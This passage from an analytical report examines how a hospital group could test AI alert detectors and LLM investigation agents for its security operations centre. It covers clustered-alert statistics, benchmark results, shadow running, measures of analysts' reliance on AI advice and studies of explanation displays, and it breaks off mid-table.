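The formula counts independent attacks, but one attack can set off hundreds of alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* replayed a recorded four-day attack and tested agents on 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Two kinds of automated web server scan set off 220 of the 225, so as evidence about the next attacker, they are closer to one case than to 225. The paper's own design, AIDA, uses separate agents to investigate an alert, challenge the conclusion and judge the dispute. It caught 218 of the 225 attack alerts, a recall of 97%. These included 217 of those 220 alerts, but AIDA missed all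 three alerts from a different kind of scan and one of the two raised when the attacker gained administrator rights.

Survey statisticians have a correction for such clusters. If alerts come in groups of $m$ and the results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ alerts are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the hospital group's 300 attack alerts come from 30 campaigns of ten alerts each, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 55 independent attacks, and a clean record supports a recall of 95% instead of 99%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises a similar objection to the safety tests that AI companies publish, some of which count repeated attempts at a single task. It also points out that a failure rate of 0% means little if the company doesn't give the number of trials.

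The same problem affects a much larger study. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared three methods on 74,909 alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications operator. Every alert had an analyst's verdict, and about half were threats. The first method, reinforcement learning, used rewards to learn which alerts to escalate. The second, an Isolation Forest, picks out alerts with unusual combinations of features. The third, an autoencoder, learns to reconstruct harmless alerts and flags any alert it reconstructs badly.

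Analysts have limited time, so the researchers required that at most 10% of escalated alerts be harmless. The 74,909 alerts contained only 503 different combinations of the seven features that the second and third methods used, and the researchers mainly ranked these combinations rather than individual alerts. Among each method's 32 top-ranked combinations, the harmless share was 0% for reinforcement learning, 0.7% for the autoencoder and 4.1% for the Isolation Forest, so all three met the limit.

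Reinforcement learning does much worse when the count is by single alert instead of by pattern. About half of the 10,487 alerts it ranked highest were harmless, which is no better than choosing at random. Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute this to ties between scores and consider the count by pattern the valid one. But analysts open individual alerts, so a method that does well only on patterns may not save them any work.

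The limit also does nothing to prevent missed threats. Of the 10,487 alerts that the Isolation Forest ranked highest, 96% were threats, but these were only about a quarter of all the threats in the test. The margin of error on the 96% is less than half a percentage point if the alerts were independent, but they came from one company over 90 days and fell into 503 patterns.

There is another reason to doubt the labels. One of the seven features is the category that the company's existing software gives each alert. This category alone ranks a random threat above a random harmless alert 99.5% of the time, and without it both the Isolation Forest and the autoencoder did worse than chance. Ghifiardi and Rachman warn that the categories may reflect analysts' past verdicts. If so, the test partly measures how closely the models' results match those of the existing software.

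### When the test differs from real use

A system can do well on a test because it, or the people who built it, had already seen the answers. A language model may have read a public dataset, or descriptions of the attack in it, during training. AIDA's designers studied how five other designs failed on the same 1,247 alerts before building their own, so its 97% recall on those alerts may be higher than it would be on new ones. On a second recorded attack, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. According to the table in *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023), one failure in 20 independent trials supports a reliability of only 78%.

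Networks also change. In the test by Chen and colleagues, accuracy on alerts about stolen credentials fell from 91% on the past alerts to 54% on the later ones. New security tools and employee applications had come into use in between, and programs new to the system caused 88% of the later harmless alerts. The system correctly dismissed about 88% of the harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47% of those from new ones. It still caught every threat, so its errors only added work for analysts.

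Moving a detector to another organisation is a bigger change. Ghifiardi and Rachman applied their trained Isolation Forest and autoencoder to 237,783 alerts from a government health agency whose software recorded different features. Threats made up 61% and 63% of the alerts the two methods selected, whereas random selection would have given 66%. A hospital group buying a detector should therefore give little weight to test results from the vendor's other customers.

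The hardest problem is that attackers adapt. The formula assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who try to evade their system. An attacker who finds a method that works will use it again, so the detector's recall against that attacker may be close to zero even if its average recall is high. Testers can find such weaknesses by trying to evade the detector, but their results depend on their skill and time, so even many failed attempts don't guarantee that a better attacker would fail.

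### Past alerts, staged attacks and shadow running

The easiest first test is to run a detector on months of stored alerts, all newer than anything used to build it. If the detector misses attacks that analysts caught at the time, the hospital group can reject it within days. Even if it catches them all, the group still won't know whether it can detect the attacks that everybody missed.

Staged attacks fill some of this gap, because the testers know what they did and when. They can also stage the rare attacks that would otherwise take 25 years to collect. But the results apply only to the kinds of attack that the testers thought of, and variations on one attack are not independent. The 794 cases in *SIR-Bench*, for example, come from 129 incident patterns. *SIR-Bench* also gives no credit for a finding unless the agent supplies concrete evidence beyond the alert, so agents can't earn credit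 by merely restating the alert.

The most recent results for language models come from *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated 56 intrusions based on published reports and hid them among 16.4 million log records, of which fewer than 0.07% belonged to an attack. An agent receives three leads, only one of them genuine, and must work out what the attacker did and cite the records that prove it. In the main study, eleven models investigated ten of the intrusions with varying sets of logs. On average, they found enough evidence to prove 44% of the attacker's actions that the logs could prove, but their reports cited enough to prove only 25%.

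Newer models can do much better than this average. With complete logs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for 80% of the provable actions, compared with 59% for MiniMax-M3 and 16% for simply looking up the three leads. These results come from ten intrusions, which are too few to predict how either model would do on the next hundred. The benchmark measures how thoroughly an agent investigates an intrusion, which is a different skill from deciding whether an alert is real.

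An average can also hide changes in what a system misses. When the researchers removed the separate network logs and kept the records from individual computers, the share of actions that the reports supported fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, even though the remaining logs contained enough evidence for them. Newly supported actions made up for most of the loss. The hospital group should therefore compare results attack by attack whenever it changes its logging.

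The last test before use is shadow running, in which the detector processes live alerts but nobody acts on its output. This shows whether it works with the current network, the real mix of alerts, missing data and busy hours. The hospital group would face about 300 real attacks in thirty days, but it could count only the ones somebody discovers, so it should also stage attacks during that month and check a sample of the unflagged alerts. Shadow running cannot show how analysts would respond to the detector, or how attackers would respond once it affected them. Ghifiardi and Rachman list a 30-day shadow run as future work.

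### Measuring the present process on the same cases

The group also needs to know what share of attacks its current process catches. A detector with 90% recall would be worse than the current process if analysts already caught 95% of attacks, but much better if they caught 60%. Figures for analysts elsewhere can't replace this measurement, because their alerts may have been easier or harder.

Analysts may be much less consistent than a centre expects. Ghifiardi and Rachman had three analysts judge the same 2,000 alerts without seeing the models' scores. One caught 99.9% of the threats, another 25% and the third 5%, and they agreed with each other no more often than they would have by chance. These figures probably understate what analysts can do, because the sessions lasted about 45 minutes, or less than a second and a half per alert, and the "correct" answers were earlier analysts' verdicts.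 Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the present process catches nearly everything.

Testing the detector and the analysts on the same attacks also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the shadow run includes 300 known attacks, some of them staged. The analysts work as usual and cannot see the detector's flags.

| | Analysts caught it | Analysts missed it |
|---|---|---|
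| Detector caught it | 240 | 30 |
| Detector missed it | 10 | 20 |

The detector caught 270 attacks and the analysts 250. Only the 40 attacks that one caught and the other missed help to show which is better, and the detector caught 30 of those. If both were equally good, each of the 40 would be like a coin toss, and the detector would catch 30 or more about once in 900 tests. This is McNemar's test, and like the others it is valid only if the attacks are independent.

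The ten attacks that only the analysts caught are worth examining closely. If they are all of one kind, replacing the analysts' search with the detector would leave the hospitals open to that kind of attack, even though the total number of misses fell.

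## Measuring whether operators rely on it when they should

In the comparison, the detector and the analysts caught 280 of the 300 attacks between them, but the analysts couldn't see the detector's flags. Whether the hospital group would catch that many depends on which flags the analysts believe once they can see them. Researchers have tried to measure operators' reliance on a system by asking how much they trust it and by recording what they do with its advice.

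### Asking operators about trust

Two questionnaires are common in this research. Jian and colleagues published one in 2000, with 12 statements about trust in automation, some favourable to the system and some unfavourable. Chancey and colleagues published the other in 2017. Its 15 statements are all favourable and cover how well a system performs, how it works and what it is for.

*Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024) used both questionnaires to test a checklist called the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). A team supported by American intelligence and homeland security agencies had based MAST on the standards for human-written intelligence reports. A rater gives a system 1 to 4 points on each of nine criteria, such as how well it identifies its sources, indicates uncertainty and explains its logic, for a total of 9 to 36.

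The researchers built two systems, each with a version meant to score high on MAST and a version meant to score low. Airport security officers used one of the systems, Facewise, which compares the photo on a traveller's ID with a live photo and recommends a verdict of same person or different people. The high-MAST version also showed a confidence score, warned of expired or altered IDs, and had a page explaining the recommendation. The officers knew that the software could be wrong, but not how often. The analysis covered 146 of the 152 officers who took part, 73 for each version.

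Intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used READIT, which groups and summarises documents, to search news about a fictional city for a terrorist threat. The researchers had planted false leads in the news. The analysts had to write a 250-word report, which the researchers scored from 1 to 5. Of the 25 analysts recruited, 23 finished.

| | Officers, low-MAST | Officers, high-MAST | Analysts, low-MAST | Analysts, high-MAST |
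|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 73 | 12 | 11 |
| MAST total | 21.0 | 26.5 | 19.9 | 27.8 |
| Trust, Jian questionnaire | 4.18 | 4.62 | 4.42 | 5.11 |
| Trust, Chancey questionnaire | 4.00 | 4.26 | 3.73 | 4.57 |
| Performance | 75% correct | 77% correct | 3.33 out of 5 | 2.82 out of 5 |

Among the officers, the high-MAST group scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher for trust on the Jian questionnaire. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the high-MAST group took two seconds longer over each decision. The Chancey questionnaire showed no significant difference in trust, so the conclusion about trust depends on the questionnaire used. Salehi and colleagues suspect that the mix of favourable and unfavourable statements in the Jian questionnaire explains the discrepancy.

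The analysts with the high-MAST version reported more trust and wrote slightly worse reports, but with such small groups neither difference in the table was significant. The only significant difference in trust was on the part of the Chancey questionnaire about the system's purpose.

People who gave a system a high MAST score also tended to say they trusted it. The same person gave both ratings in one sitting, which weakens this as evidence for the checklist. MAST scores also rose with how useful and credible people found the system, so a general liking for the software could explain the whole pattern.

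The study also didn't check whether trust matched performance. Both versions of Facewise used the same face-matching algorithm, which was right 95% of the time on its ordinary test data but only about 56% of the time on a database of difficult faces. An officer should therefore trust it much more on easy pairs than on hard ones, but a single trust score can't show whether she does. The researchers could have checked this using the officers' decisions, since each officer gave an answer before seeing the recommendation and the researchers knew the correct answers.

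### Answers before and after advice

In most experiments on reliance, the operator sees a case and answers, then sees the AI's advice and confirms or changes the answer. Without the first answer, researchers can't distinguish an operator who followed the advice from one who would have given the same answer anyway.

Suppose the hospital group tests an analyst on 200 past alerts. For each, she says whether it was a real attack, sees the AI's verdict and gives a final answer. She never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her.

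| First answers | Cases | Analyst's response | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 110 | Keeps her answer | 110 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 50 | Switches in 35 | 35 |
| Only the analyst right | 30 | Holds firm in 12 | 12 |

Two measures describe how she handles the disagreements. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of measurement methods, credit both to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches when only the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is how often she holds firm when only she is right:

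$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{35}{50} = 70\% \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{12}{30} = 40\%$$

The analyst alone was right in 140 cases, or 70%, and the AI alone in 160, or 80%. With the AI's advice, the analyst was right in 157, or 78.5%. The advice improved her accuracy, but the hospital would have done slightly better by always taking the AI's answer. If she had given the right answer whenever she or the AI had it, she would have reached 95%.

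The two measures need to be read together because they add up to about 100% for anyone who ignores the merits of the case. An analyst who always switched to the AI's answer would have a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%. One who switched at random in 70% of disagreements would score about 70% and 30%. The scores of the analyst in this example add up to 110%, so she is only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad, and with 80 disagreements even that could be luck.

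### One behaviour, several rates

Simpler measures don't capture this. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the AI's. In the example it is 173 out of 200, or 86.5%, but in 120 of those cases the analyst had already given the same answer. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the analyst adopts the AI's answer, here 53 out of 80, or 66%.

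Neither fraction shows whether she switched in the right cases. With the same agreement and switching fractions, her final accuracy would have been 93.5% if her 53 switches had included all 50 cases where only the AI was right, and 66.5% if they had included all 30 cases where only she was right.

Measures of over-reliance account for whether the analyst or the AI was right, but researchers calculate them in different ways. All the rates below describe this one analyst.

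| What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong final answers, as a share of cases where the AI was wrong | 28 of 40, or 70% |
| Switches to a wrong answer, as a share of cases where only the analyst was right | 18 of 30, or 60% |
| Switches to a wrong answer, as a share of initial disagreements | 18 of 80, or 23% |
| Switches to a wrong answer, as a share of all cases | 18 of 200, or 9% |

The 70% includes the ten cases that she and the AI both got wrong. Raees and Papangelis call this way of counting the traditional view, and about half the studies they reviewed use it. Relative self-reliance leaves those ten cases out because the advice didn't change her answer. A buyer comparing one vendor's 9% with another's 60% could easily be looking at the same behaviour.

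The under-reliance rate also depends on which cases are counted. The analyst rejected correct advice in 15 cases, which is 30% of the cases where only the AI was right, but 9% of all the cases where the AI was right.

### Identifying aircraft

The largest experiment on a military task mainly measured switching. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a 7- or 10-second time limit and parts of the aircraft hidden.

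In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They randomly varied the type of adviser, its description and whether the advice was correct.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice, and more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested. People who had got every practice round right switched less than those who had got none right. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most.

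Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, or relying on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies, and think people who know a little about AI are the most prone to it. A switching rate can't establish this, because about half the advice was correct, so a group that switches more often may fix more of its mistakes as well as make new ones. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

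An appendix to the paper does count how many switches corrected a mistake and how many introduced one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers only the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

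When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates are adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. As a share of all rounds analysed, they are 3.9% and 9.0%. The cadets seem to have been less prone to over-reliance, but the two surveys were three years apart and the design can't show that military training was the reason.

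Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. There is reason to doubt this, because the analysis seems to include rounds where the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 easier rounds should have had advice. The analysis includes 516. But if the advice is right at random half the time, it should contradict only about half of the cadets' first answers. If the analysis does include rounds where they agreed, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept her answer may have counted as rejecting it.

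The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which the paper treats as a sign of good calibration. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The result shows that cadets respond to claims about testing, which helps them only if the claims are true.

Neither experiment tested what people do when a system gives no warning, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. This matters in an operations centre because the hospital group's detector fails to flag one attack a day, and an analyst who relies on it too much may never open that alert. To measure this kind of over-reliance, the group would have to stage attacks that the detector doesn't flag and see whether analysts still find them.

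### How the first answer changes behaviour

Asking for a first answer makes people examine a case before they see the advice. Salehi and colleagues included this step in both versions of Facewise because their earlier work had found that it increased accuracy. If an organisation shows the AI's verdict first in normal work, as Elastic does, but asks for a first answer when measuring reliance, the test may overstate how well its operators perform.

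The step might also make operators defend the answer they have committed to, which would look like distrust of the AI. Kahn and colleagues note that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in the first answer.

The hospital group could deal with both problems by randomly splitting its test cases into two halves. In one half, the analysts would answer before seeing the AI's verdict. In the other, they would see it immediately, as they do at work. The group could calculate the two reliance measures from the answer-first cases, then compare final accuracy between the halves to see how much answering first had affected it. The test should also include alerts that the detector didn't flag, because otherwise the analysts could guess the AI's verdict just from being asked about an alert.

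A larger difficulty is that relative self-reliance can be measured only on cases the AI gets wrong. The 40% in the example comes from 30 cases, so the analyst's true rate could plausibly be from 25% to 58%. If the AI were wrong in 1% of cases instead of 20%, a test of 200 cases would contain only about two AI errors.

Testers can plant wrong advice to get more cases, but this may change how people behave. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who sees a wrong verdict in every fifth alert may become suspicious and check everything, though she might check much less on the job, where the same system is wrong once in a hundred alerts. Testers could keep the planted errors rare by spreading them over a longer test, but this would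 take more of the analysts' time.

### Comparison with the best available decision

Reaching the 95% in the example would require an analyst who always knew which side was right, so it is not a realistic target. A decision-theoretic benchmark is the result an ideal decision-maker would achieve given the information the operator had and the actual consequences of errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes earlier work that models reliance as this sort of decision, which depends on how likely people think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake.

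If the analyst knows only that she and the AI disagree, her best policy is to side with the AI, which is right in 50 of the 80 disagreements. She would then be right in 80% of all cases. If she switched to the AI's answer at random, at her actual rate, she would be right in about 76.6%. She was actually right in 78.5%. Siding with the AI too rarely therefore lowered her accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and choosing when to switch somewhat better than chance raised it by 1.9.

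An analyst who sides with the AI too rarely may only need to be told how accurate it is, while one who switches in the wrong cases needs help recognising its mistakes. The alerts contain clues about who is right, so an ideal analyst would do better than 80%, but it is hard to say how much better without estimating how informative those clues are.

A benchmark also needs to include the costs of errors, which accuracy and the reliance measures leave out. In 18 cases the analyst was right but gave in to the AI, and her relative self-reliance is 40% whatever those errors cost. If the AI had mistaken harmless alerts for attacks, the hospital would have isolated 18 clean laptops, at a cost of €9,000. Missing 18 attacks because the AI had called them harmless would have cost €900,000.

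Judging reliance by outcomes can even penalise good decisions. Only 9 of the hospital group's 109 daily flags are real attacks. If each flag counts as advice that an attack is under way, an analyst who isolates all 109 laptops accepts wrong advice 100 times a day and appears badly over-reliant, while one who ignores every flag is right 92% of the time. Isolating all 109 is still by far the cheaper policy, because a flagged alert has about an 8% chance of being a real attack, well above the 1% threshold. The group should therefore check whether analysts isolate laptops when the probability of an attack is above that threshold, regardless of how each alert turns out.

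### Advice about how much to send

Advice on allocation is often a number rather than a yes or no. Weight of advice measures how far an operator moves towards it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final number} - \text{first number}}{\text{advised number} - \text{first number}}$$

If a commander planned to send 4 patrols to a railway station, was advised to send 8 and sent 5, her weight of advice is 1/4, or 0.25. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

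The 0.25 doesn't show whether the commander was right to change her number. If 4 patrols were best, she should have ignored the advice. If 5 were best, she adjusted by the right amount, and if 8 were best, she adjusted too little. The night's events won't show which number was best. A simulated exercise with a known best answer could test her, but her score would depend on its assumptions about attackers.

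The measure is also undefined when the advice matches the first plan, and erratic when the two are close. A commander who planned 4 patrols, was advised to send 5 and sent 7 would score 3. Averages can mislead too. A commander who fully adopts half of the recommendations and ignores the rest averages 0.5, as does one who always moves halfway towards the advice. The average also doesn't show whether the commander who adopts only half is very good at recognising sound advice or is choosing at random.

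Unlike in the worked example, researchers studying allocation usually don't know which answers are right. This may be one reason the subject has received so little attention. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, only one used weight of advice, and only one included decisions about a numerical value.

### Who took part in the studies

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. They kept 22 studies from 729 search results, with an average of 309 participants per study. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited for online tasks, who classified birds, solved mazes, planned trips and decided on imaginary loan applications. In seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI instead of building one.

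The measures can be used in security work because they are calculated the same way for alerts as for birds, but the rates found among crowd workers can't be carried over. A crowd worker who misclassifies a bird has little to lose and little expertise to weigh against the AI's advice. A security analyst may know things about her network that the AI doesn't, like the analysts who recognised students' tunnels at the university that Banstola and colleagues studied. She also has other alerts waiting, which may leave her less time to check the advice. It is hard to guess whether she would rely on AI more or less than a crowd worker would.

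The review also found that 13 studies measured over-reliance, while only 8 measured under-reliance. Most studies observed people in a single session, so they provide little evidence of how reliance changes as operators get to know a system. Measuring reliance during live work has its own problems. The experiments with airport officers and West Point cadets are closer to security work, but neither paper reports relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

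### Reports written by language models

All these measures assume the AI gives one answer, which the operator either accepts or rejects. An LLM agent that investigates alerts writes a report instead, and an analyst can accept some of it and reject the rest. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, analysts kept some of the agent's text far more often than they agreed with its verdict. Neither rate shows whether they relied on the agent appropriately.

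Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures of reliance fail for language models. A user may exchange many messages with the model and never form a first answer without its influence. The output may also be only partly right, and some uses have no correct answer. Investigating an alert usually does have one, so reliance is easier to measure in security than in most other uses.

One of their proposals is to measure how much text the user changes. This would work badly for security reports, because an analyst can reverse the conclusion by changing a single word, from "harmless" to "malicious". Another is to define over-reliance as relying on a model and failing to achieve the desired outcome. This has the same weakness as judging the hospital's analysts by how each alert turns out.

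Their suggestion of accepting or rejecting output piece by piece is more promising. Suppose an agent correctly identifies a laptop's owner, misreads a log entry and still reaches the right verdict. An analyst who corrects the misreading and keeps the rest has relied on the agent appropriately on every point. The hospital group could divide reports into claims like these, establish which are true, and count how often analysts accept each false one.

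Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend tracking whether users verify a model's output. The hospital's systems could log which records an analyst opens before she closes a ticket. If she accepted a false claim without opening the relevant record, she probably didn't check it. If she opened the record and still missed the error, telling her to be more careful is unlikely to help, and she may need training in how to read that kind of record.

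## Choosing which explanations and confidence scores to show

An analyst who disagrees with the AI needs a way to tell which of them is right. Developers add explanations and confidence scores to help her, but an explanation can also make a wrong verdict more convincing.

### One login, five displays

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), a study of what security analysts want from explanations, includes a short log in which someone outside a company's network tries to log in as the user jsmith. The password is wrong twice, and half a minute later a third attempt succeeds. Over the next two minutes, 60 megabytes of data move between the outside address and a machine inside the network.

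Suppose the hospital group's system flags this login as a possible attack. The table gives invented examples of five things the system could show the analyst.

| Display | What the analyst might see |
|---|---|
| A model she can read directly | One point per failed attempt, three for an unfamiliar address, two for a transfer of 50 MB or more. Flag at five points. This login scores seven. |
| An explanation computed afterwards | Unfamiliar address +0.4, failed attempts +0.2, transfer size +0.1 |
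| A language model's written rationale | "An attacker guessed the password and copied 60 MB of data out of the network." |
| Cited evidence | The log records, with the time, source and destination of each event |
| A confidence score | Probability of an attack: 30% |

With the points system, the analyst can see the whole model and work out what would have changed the result. Most detectors are too complex to read this way, so developers use a separate method to estimate which details mattered. One common method, LIME, changes details of the login, records how the detector's score responds and fits a simple model to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the score among the details. Both are approximations and can misrepresent what the detector did. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the verdict. For example, the system wouldn't have flagged the login if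 jsmith had used this address before.

A written rationale is easier to read, but it is generated text and may not describe how the model reached its verdict. It can also get the facts wrong. The one in the table says that data left the network, while the log gives the outside address as the source and the inside machine as the destination. (Rastogi and colleagues also describe these transfers as a sign that data may be leaving.)

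An analyst who sees the log records can catch this error in seconds, but she can't see what the system left out. If jsmith had told the IT department he would be working from a hotel that week, the records would be accurate but misleading.

A confidence score gives no reasons for a verdict, and it helps an analyst decide whether to act only if it is a calibrated probability. The percentages that language models generate often aren't calibrated.

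### Three accounts of what explanations do

The original hope was that explanations would help people detect errors. An analyst who reads in an explanation that data left the network, and sees that none did, has a reason to doubt the AI's verdict.

A less hopeful account is that explanations persuade people whether or not the AI is right. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely examine each explanation, because that takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of the system's competence, and the mere presence of explanations improves that impression.

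In the third account, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people compare the effort of checking the AI with the effort of solving the case themselves or accepting the answer, which takes no effort. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. If the rationale for jsmith's login links each claim to a log record, checking it might take a minute. Without the links, the analyst would have to repeat most of the investigation, and on a busy night she may just accept the verdict.

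The accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for when the AI is wrong. People should accept fewer wrong verdicts if explanations help them detect errors, and more if explanations persuade them. If the effect depends on how much effort checking takes, they should accept fewer only when checking is easy.

Overall accuracy isn't enough to decide which explanations to show. If an AI is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation that persuaded them to accept all its answers would raise their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in every earlier study they reviewed, with the AI alone doing better than people who had its help and explanations. In one study about nutrition, people alone were right 46% of the time, the AI 75%, and people with the AI 74%.

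### Experiments from 2018 to 2022

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them, a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms.

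People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula, even though following them more closely would have improved their accuracy.

The researchers also included two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Anyone who could see the formula could have worked out why. Yet people who saw it stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

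They suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

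These results don't fit any of the three accounts neatly, because the formula seems to have distracted people from the apartment itself. So for jsmith's login, a note that he has never used this address may help more than a chart of the detector's weights. But such notes are harder to provide in an operations centre. The researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had chosen them. A security team would need software to pick out unusual cases, and a skilled attacker tries to look ordinary.

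Bansal and colleagues tested persuasion more directly by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's verdict and a confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced the verdict reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written or selected them.

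The small change in the average hid two larger effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts. On book reviews, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

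The 89% is encouraging for confidence scores because it is higher than what either the people or the AI achieved alone. But everyone who had the AI's help saw a score, so the experiment doesn't show how much the score added to the AI's verdict. The researchers had also calibrated the scores before showing them.

Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think before accepting AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing functions", which made them click a button to see the advice, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

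The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions in cases they would have got right without the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people reject more correct advice. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a security team that chose its display by analysts' preferences might well choose a worse one. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

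Vasconcelos and colleagues then tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes, but in mazes that took more effort to solve, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more, and people checked more carefully when a right answer earned them more money.

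The effort account also explains several earlier failures. For instance, a person checking an explanation that lists the calories in each ingredient of a meal has to estimate those calories again, which is as hard as the original task. The effort account is probably the best of the three, but mazes are unusually favourable to it because anyone who follows a wrong route can see that it is wrong. By contrast, an analyst can confirm in a minute that every log record about jsmith is genuine and still not know whether jsmith or an attacker typed the password.

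### What analysts say they want

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. Analysts preferred short summaries, known signs of attack and recommended next steps over details of how a model works. One said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". Analysts also wanted explanations to use information from their own organisation, such as whether a user normally logs in at that hour, and to connect related alerts into one account of an attack.

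Analysts who sort incoming alerts wanted explanations with a few clear facts, those who investigate incidents wanted a timeline, and the most senior analysts wanted access to the model's workings.

The study recorded opinions and did not measure whether any explanation improved decisions. Its best-known result is a curve on which trust rises with moderate detail and falls with too much. The researchers produced it by coding interview remarks for trust and detail, then averaging them. The curve is a reasonable summary of what people said, but it does not show how much detail makes analysts most accurate. Most participants came through professional contacts and referrals, so they may not be typical.

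Worryingly, participants said they would accept less accurate output when its explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence, as expected if the persuasion account is correct.

Rastogi and colleagues' example of a good explanation shows the risk. It interprets three log records as an attacker guessing a password by brute force, gaining administrator rights and possibly sending data out. It then matches this story to an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. But the entry is for the Windows command shell, and the records come from a Unix machine. The log also contains only one failed password attempt, which is weak evidence of brute force. A hurried analyst could easily accept the explanation because it is coherent and ends with an official-looking reference number.

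### Experiments with security tasks

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four displays in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each participant judged 16 constructed alerts, four with each display. One display gave only a confidence bar, one a rationale of two or three sentences, and one a counterfactual with sliders for trying out changes. The combined display gave a confidence bar and a rationale that participants could open.

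| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
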